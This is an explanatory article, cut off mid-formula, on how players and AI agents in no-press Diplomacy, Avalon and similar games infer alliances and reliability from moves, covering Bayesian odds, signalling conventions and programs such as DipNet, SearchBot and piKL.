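# Inferring alliances and reliability from other players' moves: methods and risks of opponent modelling

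## The problem: finding friends and rivals when players cannot talk

Opponent modelling means predicting how another player in a game will act, usually from that player's earlier moves. Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, trace the name to early work on competitive games such as chess, where the only other player is an opponent. In games with three or more players, the same methods also help a player find out who is on its side. Alliances in such games are often secret, unstated or short-lived, and sometimes the rules forbid players to talk, which leaves moves as the only evidence. Much of the research concerns poker, the board game Diplomacy, and the card game Avalon, in which players belong to secret teams.

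In no-press Diplomacy, also called gunboat Diplomacy, players cannot exchange messages. Suppose France orders its army in Paris into Burgundy, an empty province on the German border, and Germany orders its army in Munich into the same province. All units are equally strong, so the two armies would normally block each other and stay where they were. But when the players reveal their orders, France learns that England used its army in Belgium to support the French move. This gives France a strength of two against one, so it takes Burgundy. France now has to work out what it can infer about England from its orders alone.

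England may have supported the French move because it wants an alliance against Germany. It may only want France and Germany to fight each other while it expands somewhere else. It may have had no better use for its army in Belgium. Or it may want the French army out of Paris, which an army in Belgium can reach in two moves. Two rules in Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) narrow these explanations a little. A unit that gives support cannot move that turn, so England probably gave up something to help. And support for a moving unit works only if it names the exact move that the unit makes, so England must have guessed the French order before seeing it.

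### The rules of Diplomacy and Avalon

Diplomacy is set in the years before the First World War, and each of its seven players controls one European power: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which are supply centres, and a power can maintain one army or fleet for each centre it controls. A player with 18 centres wins, and the survivors can also agree to a draw. Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) assembled more than 150,000 games between people for *No Press Diplomacy*, and about 60% of those games ended in draws.

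Each turn, all players secretly write an order for each of their units, then reveal the orders together. A unit that holds stays in place. A unit that moves enters a neighbouring province, or attacks it if another unit is there. A unit that supports adds its strength to another unit's move or defence, provided it could itself have moved to the province in question. A fleet at sea can also convoy an army across water. An attack on a supporting unit normally cancels its support, unless the attack comes from the province the support is aimed at. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example on the same stretch of map, in which a French army in Marseilles supports the move from Paris to Burgundy. Italy can cancel that support by attacking Marseilles from Piedmont, which leaves France and Germany one against one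 again.

Two features make the game useful for studying inference. First, there are no dice, so the orders and the rules fully determine the next position, and a surprising order reflects a player's choice or mistake rather than bad luck. Second, players can support another player's units without that player's consent, and the support cannot be refused. According to the rulebook, a player needs help to survive, but whoever wants to win outright must eventually stand alone. Every alliance therefore has a point at which it is likely to break.

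In Avalon, players are assigned their allies by cards. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes the five-player version, which has three members of the Resistance and two Spies. The Spies know each other. Members of the Resistance know only their own role, except Merlin, who knows everybody's. There are up to five missions, for teams of two, three, two, three and three players, according to *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), a study of language models playing the game. For each mission, a leader proposes a team, and all five players vote on it publicly and at the same time. If a majority approves, the team goes on the mission. If not, another player proposes a team, and the Spies win if five proposals in a row are rejected.

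The members of an approved team then each play a secret card. Resistance members must play success, while Spies may play success or fail, and a single fail card makes the mission fail. Everyone learns how many fail cards there were, but not who played them. The Spies win if three missions fail. The Resistance wins after three successes unless the Spy playing the Assassin can then identify Merlin, which gives Merlin a reason to be discreet. The public record consists of the proposals, votes and mission results, and *CSP4SDG* (2025) uses it to identify roles automatically. An ordinary member of the Resistance starts with six possible pairs of Spies among the other four players and no reason to prefer any of them.

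### Why a third player changes the problem

In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players have no reason to cooperate. Each also has a policy that guarantees a certain result whatever the other does, so in principle neither needs to study the other. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, show that this changes when a third player joins. The three still cannot gain as a group, but two of them can gain at the expense of the third.

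In their game Matching, three players each choose one of two actions, say left or right. If all three choose the same action, they share one point equally. If one player differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get half a point each. If one player always chooses left, the other two do best by both choosing right, which gives them 1/2 each instead of 1/3. But a player who chooses right alone gets nothing, so each has to trust the other to choose right too. Hughes and colleagues had two simple learning programs play with someone who always chose left, each adjusting its own play independently. Unless the programs started at the cooperative solution, they ended up choosing left as well.

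Hughes and colleagues call such a position an alliance dilemma. With the other players' behaviour fixed, the remaining two would do better by both cooperating than by both refusing, but greed or fear gives each a reason to refuse. Of 1,000 randomly generated three-player games, 54% contained at least one such dilemma. These were small symmetric games with two actions per player, so the percentage does not carry over to Diplomacy, but it does suggest that the dilemma is not limited to one carefully chosen example.

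In Matching, the two players know who their partner must be, because the third never changes. Diplomacy players aren't told who their partner is. Seven players form 21 possible pairs, so the question becomes whom to cooperate with. A single move can also be both cooperative and competitive. When England supports the French army into Burgundy, the order helps France and harms Germany, and it may help France only because it harms Germany.

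Poker for more than two players is an unusual case. Anthony and colleagues point out that players often fold until only two remain, and that the rules strictly forbid collusion. A player who detects an alliance in poker has therefore found evidence of cheating, whereas in Diplomacy the player would have learned something about the state of the game.

### Policies, models and odds

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, where the situation includes only what the player knows. An ordinary Resistance member cannot follow different policies depending on whether the player on the left is a Spy, because the member cannot tell the two cases apart.

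An *opponent model* is a player's representation of how another player, whether friend or rival, chooses actions. Albrecht and Stone define a model in general as a function that takes part of the observed history as input and returns a prediction. It may predict the other player's next action, class of behaviour (such as "aggressive"), or goals and plans.

A *best response* is the policy that earns a player the most against a given set of policies for the other players. Anthony and colleagues warn that it can do arbitrarily badly if the others use different policies. A mistaken opponent model can therefore be worse than none.

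An *equilibrium* is a set of policies from which no player gains by changing only its own. In Matching, with the stubborn player fixed on left, it is an equilibrium for the other two to choose left, since either would drop from 1/3 to nothing by switching alone. It is also an equilibrium for both to choose right, which gives each of them 50% more than choosing left. But game theory does not determine which one this particular partner will play, so a player needs evidence about the partner to predict its choice.

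*Self-play* means training an agent in games against copies of itself. Paquette and colleagues used it on DipNet, their Diplomacy program, with one neural network playing all seven powers. An agent trained this way may be unprepared for partners who play differently. But DeepRole, the Avalon agent of Serrino and colleagues, trained only by self-play and still outperformed people on a public website, both as a teammate and as an opponent.

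What connects an opponent model to a belief about alliances is Bayes' rule. For two competing hypotheses it is easiest to use in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with A for "England is an ally", R for "England is a rival" and m for the observed move,

P(A | m) / P(R | m) = [P(A) / P(R)] × [P(m | A) / P(m | R)]

The prior odds describe France's belief before the move and the posterior odds its belief afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the move is from an ally than from a rival, and both of its probabilities come from opponent models: one policy for England as an ally, another for England as a rival. With invented numbers for the turn in Burgundy:

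Suppose a player thinks there is a 0.25 probability that another player is an ally, which is odds of 1/3. An ally would give support with probability 0.30 and a rival with probability 0.05, so support is six times as likely from an ally. Seeing support therefore multiplies the odds by 6, from 1/3 to 2, and raises the probability of alliance to 2/3.

So one helpful order moves France from thinking an alliance unlikely to thinking it likely, though far from certain. If a rival in England's position would have given the support just as often as an ally, the ratio would be 1 and France should not change its mind, however friendly the order looks. A rival pretending to be an ally picks its moves with this in mind. With more than two hypotheses, a player multiplies the prior probability of each by the probability of the observed moves under it, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Serrino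 and colleagues do this for all 60 ways of dealing the roles in five-player Avalon.

### Three questions that are easily confused

France may want to know whether England is an ally now, what it will order next turn, or whether it will stay loyal once it could gain from betrayal. Evidence that answers one of these questions can be nearly useless for another.

DipNet predicted most human orders even without information about alliances. Paquette and colleagues tested how often it predicted the order a human player gave to a unit, given the correct orders for the units before it in the same turn. Accuracy was 61.3% when DipNet also had the previous turn's orders, which show who has been helping whom, and 60.3% for a version that had only the current board. A unit's next order therefore seems to depend mostly on the current position. The previous turn's orders mattered more for predicting support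 orders. For the sixteenth unit in the sequence, accuracy on support orders was 32.2% with them and 25.9% without.

Good results don't prove good prediction either. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had language models play repeated hide-and-seek against programs whose inner workings were known, so that they could score the models' forecasts separately from their winnings. Training on recorded games raised the winnings of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, against an opponent that models how others learn. Yet on six test histories its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 that a constant guess of 50% would have scored. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, chose the best action in 66.7% of decisions unaided and in 96.3% when the researchers supplied the opponent's actual beliefs. Asking it to write down its own estimate of those beliefs first did not reliably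 improve its forecasts. The samples are small and the game has only two players, but the wide gap between GPT-5.4's two scores suggests that the main difficulty is getting information from the moves rather than acting on it.

*Reliability* here means the probability that a player who now acts as an ally will keep doing so when betrayal would be advantageous. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a no-press Diplomacy game in which Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, played Austria and Diplodocus, Meta AI's agent, played Italy. After an early incursion, Diplodocus repeatedly supported Austrian units to hold, for no tactical purpose. Zijlstra began to cooperate and left Austria slightly open, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. Even if Zijlstra was right that the two were cooperating, he could not infer from this how long the cooperation would last.

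### Degrees of silence

Players who cannot talk may still have quite different amounts of information. In a single round of Matching, a player has only its prior, because nobody has sent a message or made an earlier move.

When a game lasts many turns, players can communicate through their moves. In no-press Diplomacy this is the only way to communicate, and newcomers can miss it entirely. In *Communication in No-Press Diplomacy*, Szykman recalls assuming in a first game that it was every player for themselves, and losing quickly to people who knew how to signal through their orders. Dharna and colleagues note that poker similarly limits communication to the size and timing of bets. Some versions of Diplomacy give players another way to signal by allowing impossible orders, which have no effect on the board but which the other players can read.

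In Avalon without conversation, players also vote silently on proposed teams. A vote against a team helps block it and shows the other players what the voter thinks of that team, or wants them to believe. Votes are easier to compare than Diplomacy orders because all five players vote on the same team at the same time.

Fixed contract forms let players communicate more, but only through certain types of proposal. DAIDE, a framework for Diplomacy-playing programs, has 14 levels of artificial language, numbered from 0 to 130. A program at level 0 is silent, while one at level 20 can propose peace, alliances and particular orders. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) designed Diplomacy agents that agree on contracts of this kind. Two members of the team, Bachrach and Kramár (2022), add in *AI for the board game Diplomacy* that sanctions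 for broken promises help keep such agents honest. A contract makes the partner's declared intention plain, but unless something enforces it, the partner's reliability remains as uncertain as before.

A player that can observe only actions or votes must first pick out the moves that an ally and a rival would make with different probabilities, since the rest carry no information about alliance. It then models how each other player would act as an ally, as a rival and as a pretended ally, and updates the odds by comparing those predictions with the actual moves. If the teams are hidden, as in Avalon, it has to weigh whole line-ups rather than one suspect at a time, because clearing one player makes the others more likely to be rivals. It needs some idea of who its allies are before it can estimate how long they will remain allies and decide how much of its own position to leave undefended.

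## Which moves are evidence of an alliance

Many moves in Diplomacy have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an ally and a rival would make them about equally often. Suppose France opens by moving its army from Marseilles into Spain, an adjacent empty supply centre. France gains from this whether it plans to befriend England or attack it, so England learns almost nothing from the order. The same is true of most captures of empty centres and most defences of threatened ones.

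An order that helps another player is much stronger evidence of an alliance if the mover passed up something better for itself, because a rival would rarely do that. To recognise such an order, an observer has to work out which orders would have been best for the mover. In YanksFan47's forum discussion *Gunboat Strategies* (2018), a player named President Eden calls being able to "play everyone's turn at once" the hardest and most important skill in no-press Diplomacy.

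Not attacking can also be evidence of an alliance. vDiplomacy, a website for playing Diplomacy and its variants, advises players that they can signal friendly intentions simply by not attacking. The more likely a rival would have been to attack, the more France can infer from a quiet turn. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ally would attack France this turn with probability 0.05 and a rival with probability 0.60. The probability of no attack is then 0.95 from an ally and 0.40 from a rival, so a quiet turn multiplies the odds of alliance by about 2.4. But if a rival is busy elsewhere and would attack with probability only 0.10, the multiplier is about 1.06, and France should barely change its estimate.

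*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (2015), a study of online Diplomacy games, treats players who support each other as working together and players who attack each other as working against each other. Anthony and colleagues define hostility more broadly. A power intrudes on another if it moves into a province where the other has a unit, enters or occupies one of the other's supply centres, or successfully supports or convoys such a move. When they measure how peaceful a game is, they leave out pairs of powers that had no way to intrude on each other that turn. For example, early peace between England and Turkey is not a sign of friendship, because they start at opposite ends of the map.

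### Signals made with ordinary orders

Some moves serve mainly to communicate, and many of these are ordinary legal orders. Szykman catalogued such moves in 1995 for The Diplomatic Pouch, an online magazine about Diplomacy.

The most obvious move is to support another power's unit. On the first turn, Italy can propose peace to Austria by ordering its army in Venice to support the Austrian fleet in Trieste. If the fleet moves away, the support has no effect, but Austria will still see the offer when the players reveal their orders. To propose an alliance, a player can support an attack on a third power, or a move clearly directed toward that power.

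A player can also use support to suggest a move that the other player has not yet thought of. If Germany orders its unit in Holland to support a French move from Picardy to Belgium, France can read the order as a request and can make the move on the next turn.

A player can propose a demilitarised zone by bouncing its own units. For example, France can order its armies in Paris and Marseilles to both move into Burgundy. Neither gets in, and an unsupported German army from Munich can't get in either. Szykman interprets this as an offer to keep Burgundy empty. The bounce is weaker evidence of an alliance than the support from Venice, because France would want to keep the German army out of Burgundy even if it were planning a war.

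Two powers can also work together to keep a province empty. If Russia and Austria each order an army into Galicia every turn, the armies keep bouncing and neither power gains the province. Instead of arranging a bounce in Burgundy, France could stay out and hope that Germany does too, but then Germany may move in.

Late in the game, players use similar orders to propose a draw, such as supporting units of all the other powers to hold, or waiving builds. Each winter, a player with more supply centres than units may build new units, and one who declines to do so is probably not planning to expand. But Szykman points out that a player who wants a draw may still need extra units for defence, so the others should not take every build as a sign of ambition.

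### Signals that need impossible orders

Other signals in the catalogue work only if the game accepts orders that cannot succeed. The best known is an order to convoy another player's army to Switzerland. No unit can enter Switzerland, so the order has no military purpose, and players understand it as an offer of peace. If three powers remain, a player can propose a draw by ordering such a convoy for an army from each of the other two.

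Players can also use convoy orders to make more specific proposals. A player can propose an alliance by ordering a convoy for the other player's army to a common enemy's supply centre. An Austrian fleet can order a convoy for the Russian army in Warsaw to Prussia, which suggests that Russia should send the army north and leave Galicia empty. Szykman's most extreme example is a Russian army in Warsaw ordered to support an army from Paris to London when there is no army in Paris. The order is impossible for several reasons, but France can still see that Russia wants it to attack England.

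Whether players can do this depends on who or what processes the orders. A person processing them by hand can accept almost anything. The email program that many players used in the 1990s was stricter, and Szykman tested what it would accept. The program enforced the usual limits on support orders, so players could use supports to suggest only moves close to their own units. It also rejected orders involving nonexistent units.

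The program was much less strict about convoys. Even a fleet in port could order one, and the order could name an army far inland and any land province as its destination, including Switzerland. This made fleets the most useful units for signalling, although they could not suggest a move by another player's fleet or an attack on a sea province.

DPjudge's *Rules Affecting All Games* describes an optional rule under which the server accepts improper orders, marks them as invalid in the published results and makes the units hold. It says this allows limited communication in no-press games. Backstabbr's *How To Play* says the site deliberately accepts illegal orders to make lying easier, and Backstabbr adds elsewhere that a player planning a betrayal can then pass off a bad move as a mistake. An impossible order on such a site may therefore be a message, a mistake or cover for a betrayal. Other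 players may also miss a signal. On vDiplomacy, for example, failed supports appear only on the large map.

### Orders between other players

In no-press Diplomacy, everyone sees all the orders, so players can't communicate privately. Szykman therefore advises players to read all the results each turn, including orders that don't involve them. Players who look only for attacks on their own units will miss a distant power's suggestion that a neighbour attack them. The suggestion may not name them or any of their units. If Russia has eliminated Turkey, a power that uses an order to propose an attack on Smyrna, in Turkey, is proposing an attack on Russia.

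Orders between two other powers also help a player decide whom to approach. When England supports the French army into Burgundy, Germany learns that England was willing to help Germany's enemy. England and France each know their own plans, but otherwise Italy has as much information about them as they have about each other. If Italy concludes that they are allies, it should expect an attack on one to bring in the other, and Germany may be keen to cooperate.

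### How often support makes a difference

Paquette and colleagues measured how often players support foreign units and how often this changes the outcome. They defined two ratios:

cross-power support ratio = supports for foreign units / all supports

effective cross-power support ratio = decisive supports for foreign units / supports for foreign units

A support is decisive if the attack or defence would have failed without it. The figures for people come from recorded games, including about 33,000 without messages and 105,000 with private messages. For each version of DipNet, Paquette and colleagues ran 1,000 games in which it played all seven powers. The last column of the table is the product of the two ratios.

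| Players | Supports for foreign units | Share of these that were decisive | Decisive foreign supports per 1,000 supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% | 11 |
| People, public messages only | 11.8% | 12.1% | 14 |
| People, private messages | 14.4% | 23.6% | 34 |
| DipNet, trained on human games | 7.4% | 10.2% | 8 |
| DipNet, after self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% | 5 |
| DipNet without information about the board | 12.1% | 0.62% | fewer than 1 |

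People supported other players' units about as often in games without messages as in games with private messages, but their support was decisive only a third as often. Paquette and colleagues conclude that communication makes cooperation more effective. A likely reason is that players who can talk can agree on matching orders beforehand.

The ratios can't show how many of the other 92% of foreign supports in no-press games were signals, because some may have been help that turned out to be useless or unnecessary. The other player may have ordered a different move, nobody may have attacked the protected unit, or the attack might have succeeded anyway. Even with private messages, when players had little need to signal through their units, about 76% of foreign supports were not decisive. The ratios may also miss some signals entirely, since the researchers' game engine rules out invalid orders.

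Support that a rival would have been unlikely to give is evidence of friendship, even if it turns out to have no effect. When Italy orders its unit in Venice to support the Austrian fleet in Trieste, it does not yet know whether the fleet will stay there or whether anyone will attack it. Austria should therefore judge the order by what Italy could have expected at the time.

The results for the programs show that simply counting supports can mislead. After self-play, DipNet gave a larger share of its supports to foreign units, but the share that were decisive fell by about half. Paquette and colleagues concluded that its ability to coordinate had deteriorated, although the first ratio alone might suggest that it had become more cooperative. The version without information about the board could not identify which units needed help. It came close to the human rate of foreign support, but almost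 none of its support was decisive.

Anthony and colleagues instead counted a foreign support as successful if the other player's unit made the supported move or, for a support to hold, did not move. Support for a unit that nobody attacks can thus be successful without being decisive. This measure reflects coordination more closely than the one used by Paquette and colleagues, which is closer to a measure of how much the help was worth.

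They also separated supports to hold from supports to move. Their own training method, which repeatedly looks for better replies to earlier policies, substantially reduced supports to hold and increased supports to move. The difference matters for inferring alliances because a support to hold mainly protects its recipient, while a support to move often also works against a third player.

An agent that Anthony and colleagues trained with the same self-play algorithm as DipNet gave both kinds less often, but with a higher rate of success. This may be compatible with the apparently opposite finding of Paquette and colleagues that self-play made foreign support more common and less effective, because the two teams used different measures. Anthony and colleagues measured foreign supports as a share of all actions, while Paquette and colleagues measured them as a share of all supports. An agent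 that rarely supports any unit, including its own, can score low on the first measure and high on the second. The teams also defined effective support differently.

### The cost of a signal

Szykman warns that players who use a unit to signal often give up a chance to attack, defend or improve their position, and advises them to wait until they have a unit to spare.

A signal can also be more believable when a player gives something up to send it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an ally with an idle fleet would order a convoy to Switzerland with probability 0.60, and a rival would do so with probability 0.30. Seeing that order doubles the odds of an alliance. Now suppose that a player gives up a promising attack to support a neighbour, which an ally would do with probability 0.20 and a rival with probability 0.02. This signal is rarer, but it multiplies the odds by ten. A rival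 has less reason to make the sacrifice because it doesn't expect the benefits of an alliance in return.

This argument fails if a rival expects to gain more from deceiving its neighbour than it gives up by sending the signal. It also depends on the observer's estimate of what the rival gave up. If Austria thinks the army in Venice could have taken a supply centre, it should treat the support for Trieste as stronger evidence of an alliance than if the army had no other useful move.

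Szykman's advice to use spare units therefore keeps players safer but makes their signals less convincing. The trade-off is hardest at the start of the game, when most powers have only three units and a single signal can take up a third of their forces. In the discussion that YanksFan47 started, swordsman3003 warns that players who make weak moves are often chosen as early targets because they look likely to collapse when attacked, so an offer of friendship to one neighbour may invite an attack from another.

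A player can sometimes choose an order that is useful in itself and also sends a message. But the more useful the order is to the sender, the more likely a rival would have given it too. Szykman also suggests sending the same message in several ways at once if enough units are free, so the other player is less likely to miss it.

### Friendly moves that look hostile, and hostile moves that look friendly

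Players write their orders at the same time, so they can't check whether they have understood each other before they act. Suppose Russia and Austria have been keeping Galicia empty by bouncing there every turn. Austria decides it can trust Russia and uses its army elsewhere. Russia orders its usual move, expecting another bounce, and its army enters Galicia. Austria now has a Russian army on its border, even though Russia only repeated its order from the turn before. Austria will learn more from the next turn, when Russia can either withdraw or keep advancing.

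The repeated bounces were ambiguous too, because two players whose armies collide in Galicia may be enforcing an agreement or fighting over the province. Szykman suggests looking at what they do with their other units. If they wanted Galicia, they would probably support their armies there or attack each other somewhere else.

A player can also recognise a signal as friendly and still misunderstand what it offers. In one of Szykman's examples, England orders a convoy for a German unit from Holland to Norway, meaning to suggest an alliance against Russia. Germany thinks England is offering to carry the unit, and orders it to Norway on the next turn. England, which expected Germany to attack Russia in some other way, attacks Norway itself. Germany has wasted a move and may feel deceived, although England was sincere. Similarly, if a player supports a neighbour once as a sign of peace, the neighbour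 may rely on the same support next turn and lose a supply centre without it.

*DipLLM* (2025), a paper about a language model that plays no-press Diplomacy, describes support orders as implying alliances. This is a reasonable first guess, but some supports are hostile. In an example from Hoyt's *Malicious Support*, Austria orders its armies in Galicia and Vienna into Budapest so that they will bounce and leave Budapest empty for a new unit. Russia supports the army from Galicia, which therefore enters Budapest and blocks the build. An observer who counted supports would wrongly record that Russia had helped Austria.

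In another trick, which Hoyt calls malicious support, a player supports an enemy's attack on the player's own ally. A unit forced out of a province may retreat to a neighbouring one, which can put it somewhere it could not otherwise have reached. Hoyt describes a game with messages in which Italy and Austria were allied against France. Italy supported two attacks that it expected France to make on Austrian units, so that those units could retreat to places where they would threaten France more. France made neither attack, so the plan had no effect, but Italy's orders alone would have suggested that it was allied with France against Austria.

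Some players also give support just to confuse everyone. In the *Gunboat Strategies* discussion, taylornottyler enjoys guessing when another player is about to take a province, especially one of taylornottyler's own, and supporting the move because it makes no sense. If such players are common, rivals give support more often than tactics alone would suggest, and each support is weaker evidence of an alliance.

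An observer can guard against some of these errors by asking who gained from the order and whether it fits the player's other moves. Russia's support into Budapest deprived Austria of a new unit. Italy supported France while its own units were mixed in with Austria's and attacking the same enemy. A single order like Italy's should not outweigh several turns of cooperation.

### Why signals need shared conventions

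Support helps its recipient even if the recipient has never heard of signalling. An order to convoy to Switzerland has no practical use and signals peace only to players who have learned the convention, so it looks like a mistake to a newcomer.

This also affects what players can infer from a missing signal. Suppose a player who knows the convention would order the convoy with probability 0.60 as an ally and 0.10 as a rival. If everyone knows the convention, the absence of a convoy multiplies the odds of alliance by 0.40/0.90, or about 0.44. But if only one player in ten knows it, the multiplier is 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95. A missing signal is therefore very weak evidence against an alliance when the players are strangers.

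In the cooperative card game Hanabi, conventions matter even though nobody has a reason to lie. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give each other only limited hints. A group may agree that a hint about a certain card also means that its holder should play it at once. A newcomer who doesn't know this will learn the card's colour or number but miss the instruction.

Programs that learn only by playing against themselves can have the same problem. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, cite earlier research in which such programs did poorly with people or humanlike programs in both Hanabi and no-press Diplomacy. They attribute this to the huge number of possible conventions in a complex game, of which people may use only a few. A program that invents its own conventions is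 unlikely to arrive at the same ones, just as it would be very unlikely to invent English.

One of these programs, DORA, learned Diplomacy without any human games. It reached a superhuman level in a two-player version, where it needed no allies. In the full seven-player game it played very well with copies of itself, but Bakhtin and colleagues report that it played poorly with other agents. DeepRole's success with people in Avalon shows that this problem does not arise in every game with allies.

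## Building a model of how a player would act

To judge whether a move came from an ally or a rival, a player needs to know how each would have played. People usually do this by imagining themselves in the other player's position. In the discussion that YanksFan47 started, President Eden suggests beginning with the obvious orders, such as a guaranteed capture of a supply centre in the autumn, and then looking for the reply that punishes them most. This is harder when the other player has two about equally good options.

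Another contributor, swordsman3003, explains that the obvious orders are a good place to start because good players agree on which moves are strong, which often makes those moves predictable. But a player who always makes the strongest move is easy to counter, so it helps to mix in slightly weaker moves that are harder to guess.

A prediction can therefore draw on what people usually do in a position and on what would benefit this player most. Programs that play no-press Diplomacy differ mainly in how they combine the two.

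### Imitating human players

A program can learn what people usually do from records of past games. Paquette and colleagues trained DipNet on a collection of 156,468 games between people, keeping the last 5% for testing. About two thirds of the games had private messages, which the collection leaves out. DipNet was therefore often learning from moves that players may have agreed on in conversations missing from its data.

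DipNet takes as input the current board and the orders from the last movement phase. It stores the orders in a form meant to show who is friendly with whom. For England's support of the French move into Burgundy, DipNet records the unit's type (army), its owner (England), the type of order (support) and the owner of the supported unit (France). It also records which power has a unit or a supply centre in the target province, and who owns any supply centre there. The entry for France marks a friend, and the entry for the power in the target province marks an enemy.

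In this example the enemy entry stays blank because Burgundy was empty and has no supply centre. The network must infer that the order hurt Germany from the German army's own order to enter Burgundy, which it can do because it repeatedly combines each province's information with that of its neighbours. DipNet then goes through a power's units one at a time and gives every legal order a probability, based partly on the orders it has already given to earlier units.

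DipNet predicted 61.3% of single orders correctly when it was given the correct orders for the earlier units, and 47.5% when it had to rely on its own predictions for them. It got a power's complete set of orders right 23.5% of the time. An untrained network restricted to legal orders matched 6.6% of single orders.

Relationships could matter a lot even though the gap between DipNet and the version without last turn's orders was only one point. The board already shows much about them. For example, if Germany has three armies on the French border and none facing Russia, anyone can see whom it is fighting without last turn's orders. An ally and a rival would also give most of the same orders, so even perfect knowledge of alliances would help little on average. The gap was larger for support orders, where relationships matter more. In games against copies of itself, 10.2% of DipNet's foreign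 supports were decisive, compared with 7.5% for the version that had only the board.

The test also gave DipNet the correct orders for units it had already predicted. If one of those orders had an English unit supporting France, last turn's orders are less useful for predicting the next unit's order. When DipNet had to use its own predictions instead, the gap grew to almost two points, 47.5% against 45.6%.

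But the gap doesn't prove that DipNet infers alliances either. Last turn's orders could help simply because players often repeat themselves. Paquette and colleagues found that accuracy fell by the same amount, to 60.3%, when they kept the orders but cut the network from 16 layers to two. They concluded that one turn of orders was enough to infer current relationships. But because DipNet sees only one turn, it can't distinguish a partner of six years from one of six months if the board and the latest orders are the same. A more direct test would be to give it the same board after friendly orders and after hostile ones, and compare its predictions.

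Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of a model used to calculate likelihood ratios. It measures only how often the model's top prediction is correct, while Bayes' rule uses the probability of the order the player actually gave. The most revealing orders tend to be rare, and a model whose top prediction is usually correct can still be badly wrong about whether a rare order has a probability of 1% or 5%.

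Later teams changed what the network learns from. Anthony and colleagues replaced the entries for friends and enemies with the previous board and a learned representation of every action since then. Together with other changes to the network, this raised accuracy by 4–5%, which suggests that programmers do not have to label friends and enemies by hand. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, criticised DipNet's training for imitating only players who finished with at least seven supply centres. That restriction makes sense for a program meant to win, but an opponent model also has to predict the players who are going to lose.

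Imitation assumes that this player will act like the people in the data. It needs many games, and its predictions average over careful and careless players, and over allies and rivals. It also tends to be least reliable in positions that are rare in the data.

### Working out what would benefit the player most

Instead of asking what people usually do, a program can search for the orders that would serve a player best. Anthony and colleagues do this with a method they call sampled best response. To choose orders for France, the program draws a set of candidate orders for France and a set of guesses at what the other six players will order. It combines each candidate with each guess, works out the resulting positions, and has a value network estimate how well France would do from there. It then picks the candidate with the highest average:

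estimated value of candidate c = (1/B) × sum of V(position after c and guess k), for k = 1 to B

Here B is the number of guesses and V is the value network's estimate. The guesses come from an opponent model, so the method needs one before it can run. France can predict England's moves by running the same calculation from England's side.

Anthony and colleagues began this step with a network that imitated people. They computed best responses to it, had agents play games using those responses, trained a new network on the games, and then repeated the process with the new network. If each version responds only to the one before, the process can cycle through the same strategies, so some variants respond to a mixture of all earlier versions. The best of these, FPPI-2, scored 19.4% when one copy played six copies of DipNet, where seven equal players would score 14.3% each. One DipNet playing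 six copies of FPPI-2 scored 0.8%.

A best response makes a poor opponent model by itself because it is normally a single action. The model gives that action a probability of 1 and every other action a probability of 0. If England does anything else, Bayes' rule reduces the probability of the hypothesis to 0, and no later evidence can raise it.

Gray and colleagues instead looked for an equilibrium among all seven players. Their program, SearchBot, starts from an imitation model and lists the likeliest actions for every power, usually up to five per unit. It then plays out the turn hundreds or thousands of times, each time raising the probability of actions that would have done better against what the others had just chosen. It evaluates each outcome by simulating the next two or three movement phases with everyone following the imitation model, then applying a value network. SearchBot plays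 its own part of the resulting solution.

SearchBot played 116 games anonymously on the website webDiplomacy. Its average score was 26.6%, compared with 14.3% for human players. It ranked 17th of 901 no-press players in a rating system that adjusts for opponents' strength. The team kept improving the program during the three months of games, so the rank reflects more than one version.

Gray and colleagues also built a program that plays a best response to the imitation model. Against six copies of that model, it scored 69.3%, compared with 52.7% for SearchBot. Against six SearchBots, it scored 11.1%, less than an equal one-seventh share. The best response therefore did better than SearchBot's equilibrium strategy when its opponent model was exactly right, but worse when the opponents were also searching.

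However, an equilibrium can be a very inaccurate model of people. Gray and colleagues give the full results of one search for the first turn of the game. For Turkey, the imitation model gave a probability of 62% to an opening in which the army in Smyrna moves to Constantinople, and 25% to one that differs only in sending that army to Armenia, next to the Russian supply centre of Sevastopol. After the search, the probabilities were 3% and 83%, even though the estimated values of the two openings were very close, at 0.128 and 0.138 on a scale where the seven players' scores add up to 1.

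If Russia used these results to interpret the moves of a human playing Turkey, it would treat the move to Armenia as routine, even though the imitation model gave it a probability of only a quarter, and might miss an early sign of hostility. The search's high probabilities are also partly due to chance, because SearchBot uses the policy from the final round, which depends on random draws and often puts nearly all the probability on one action. Russia would get a more sensible prediction by averaging many searches.

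Equilibrium search assumes that everyone evaluates positions the same way and acts on small differences in value. With more than two players, there is also no guarantee that the others will play their parts of the solution the program has found.

### Keeping the search close to human habit

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested how well programs trained by self-play predict human orders in no-press Diplomacy. DORA, which learned without any human games, was right 29.1% of the time. A related program that first learned to imitate humans and then trained by self-play reached 37.8%. Both were far less accurate than programs trained only to imitate humans.

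To combine the two approaches, Jacob and colleagues developed piKL. It assumes that each player tries to score well but pays a penalty for departing from what a human would do. The penalty is a number, λ (lambda), times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. Once the search has settled, the policy that best balances the two follows a simple rule:

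probability of an action ∝ human probability × exp(value / λ)

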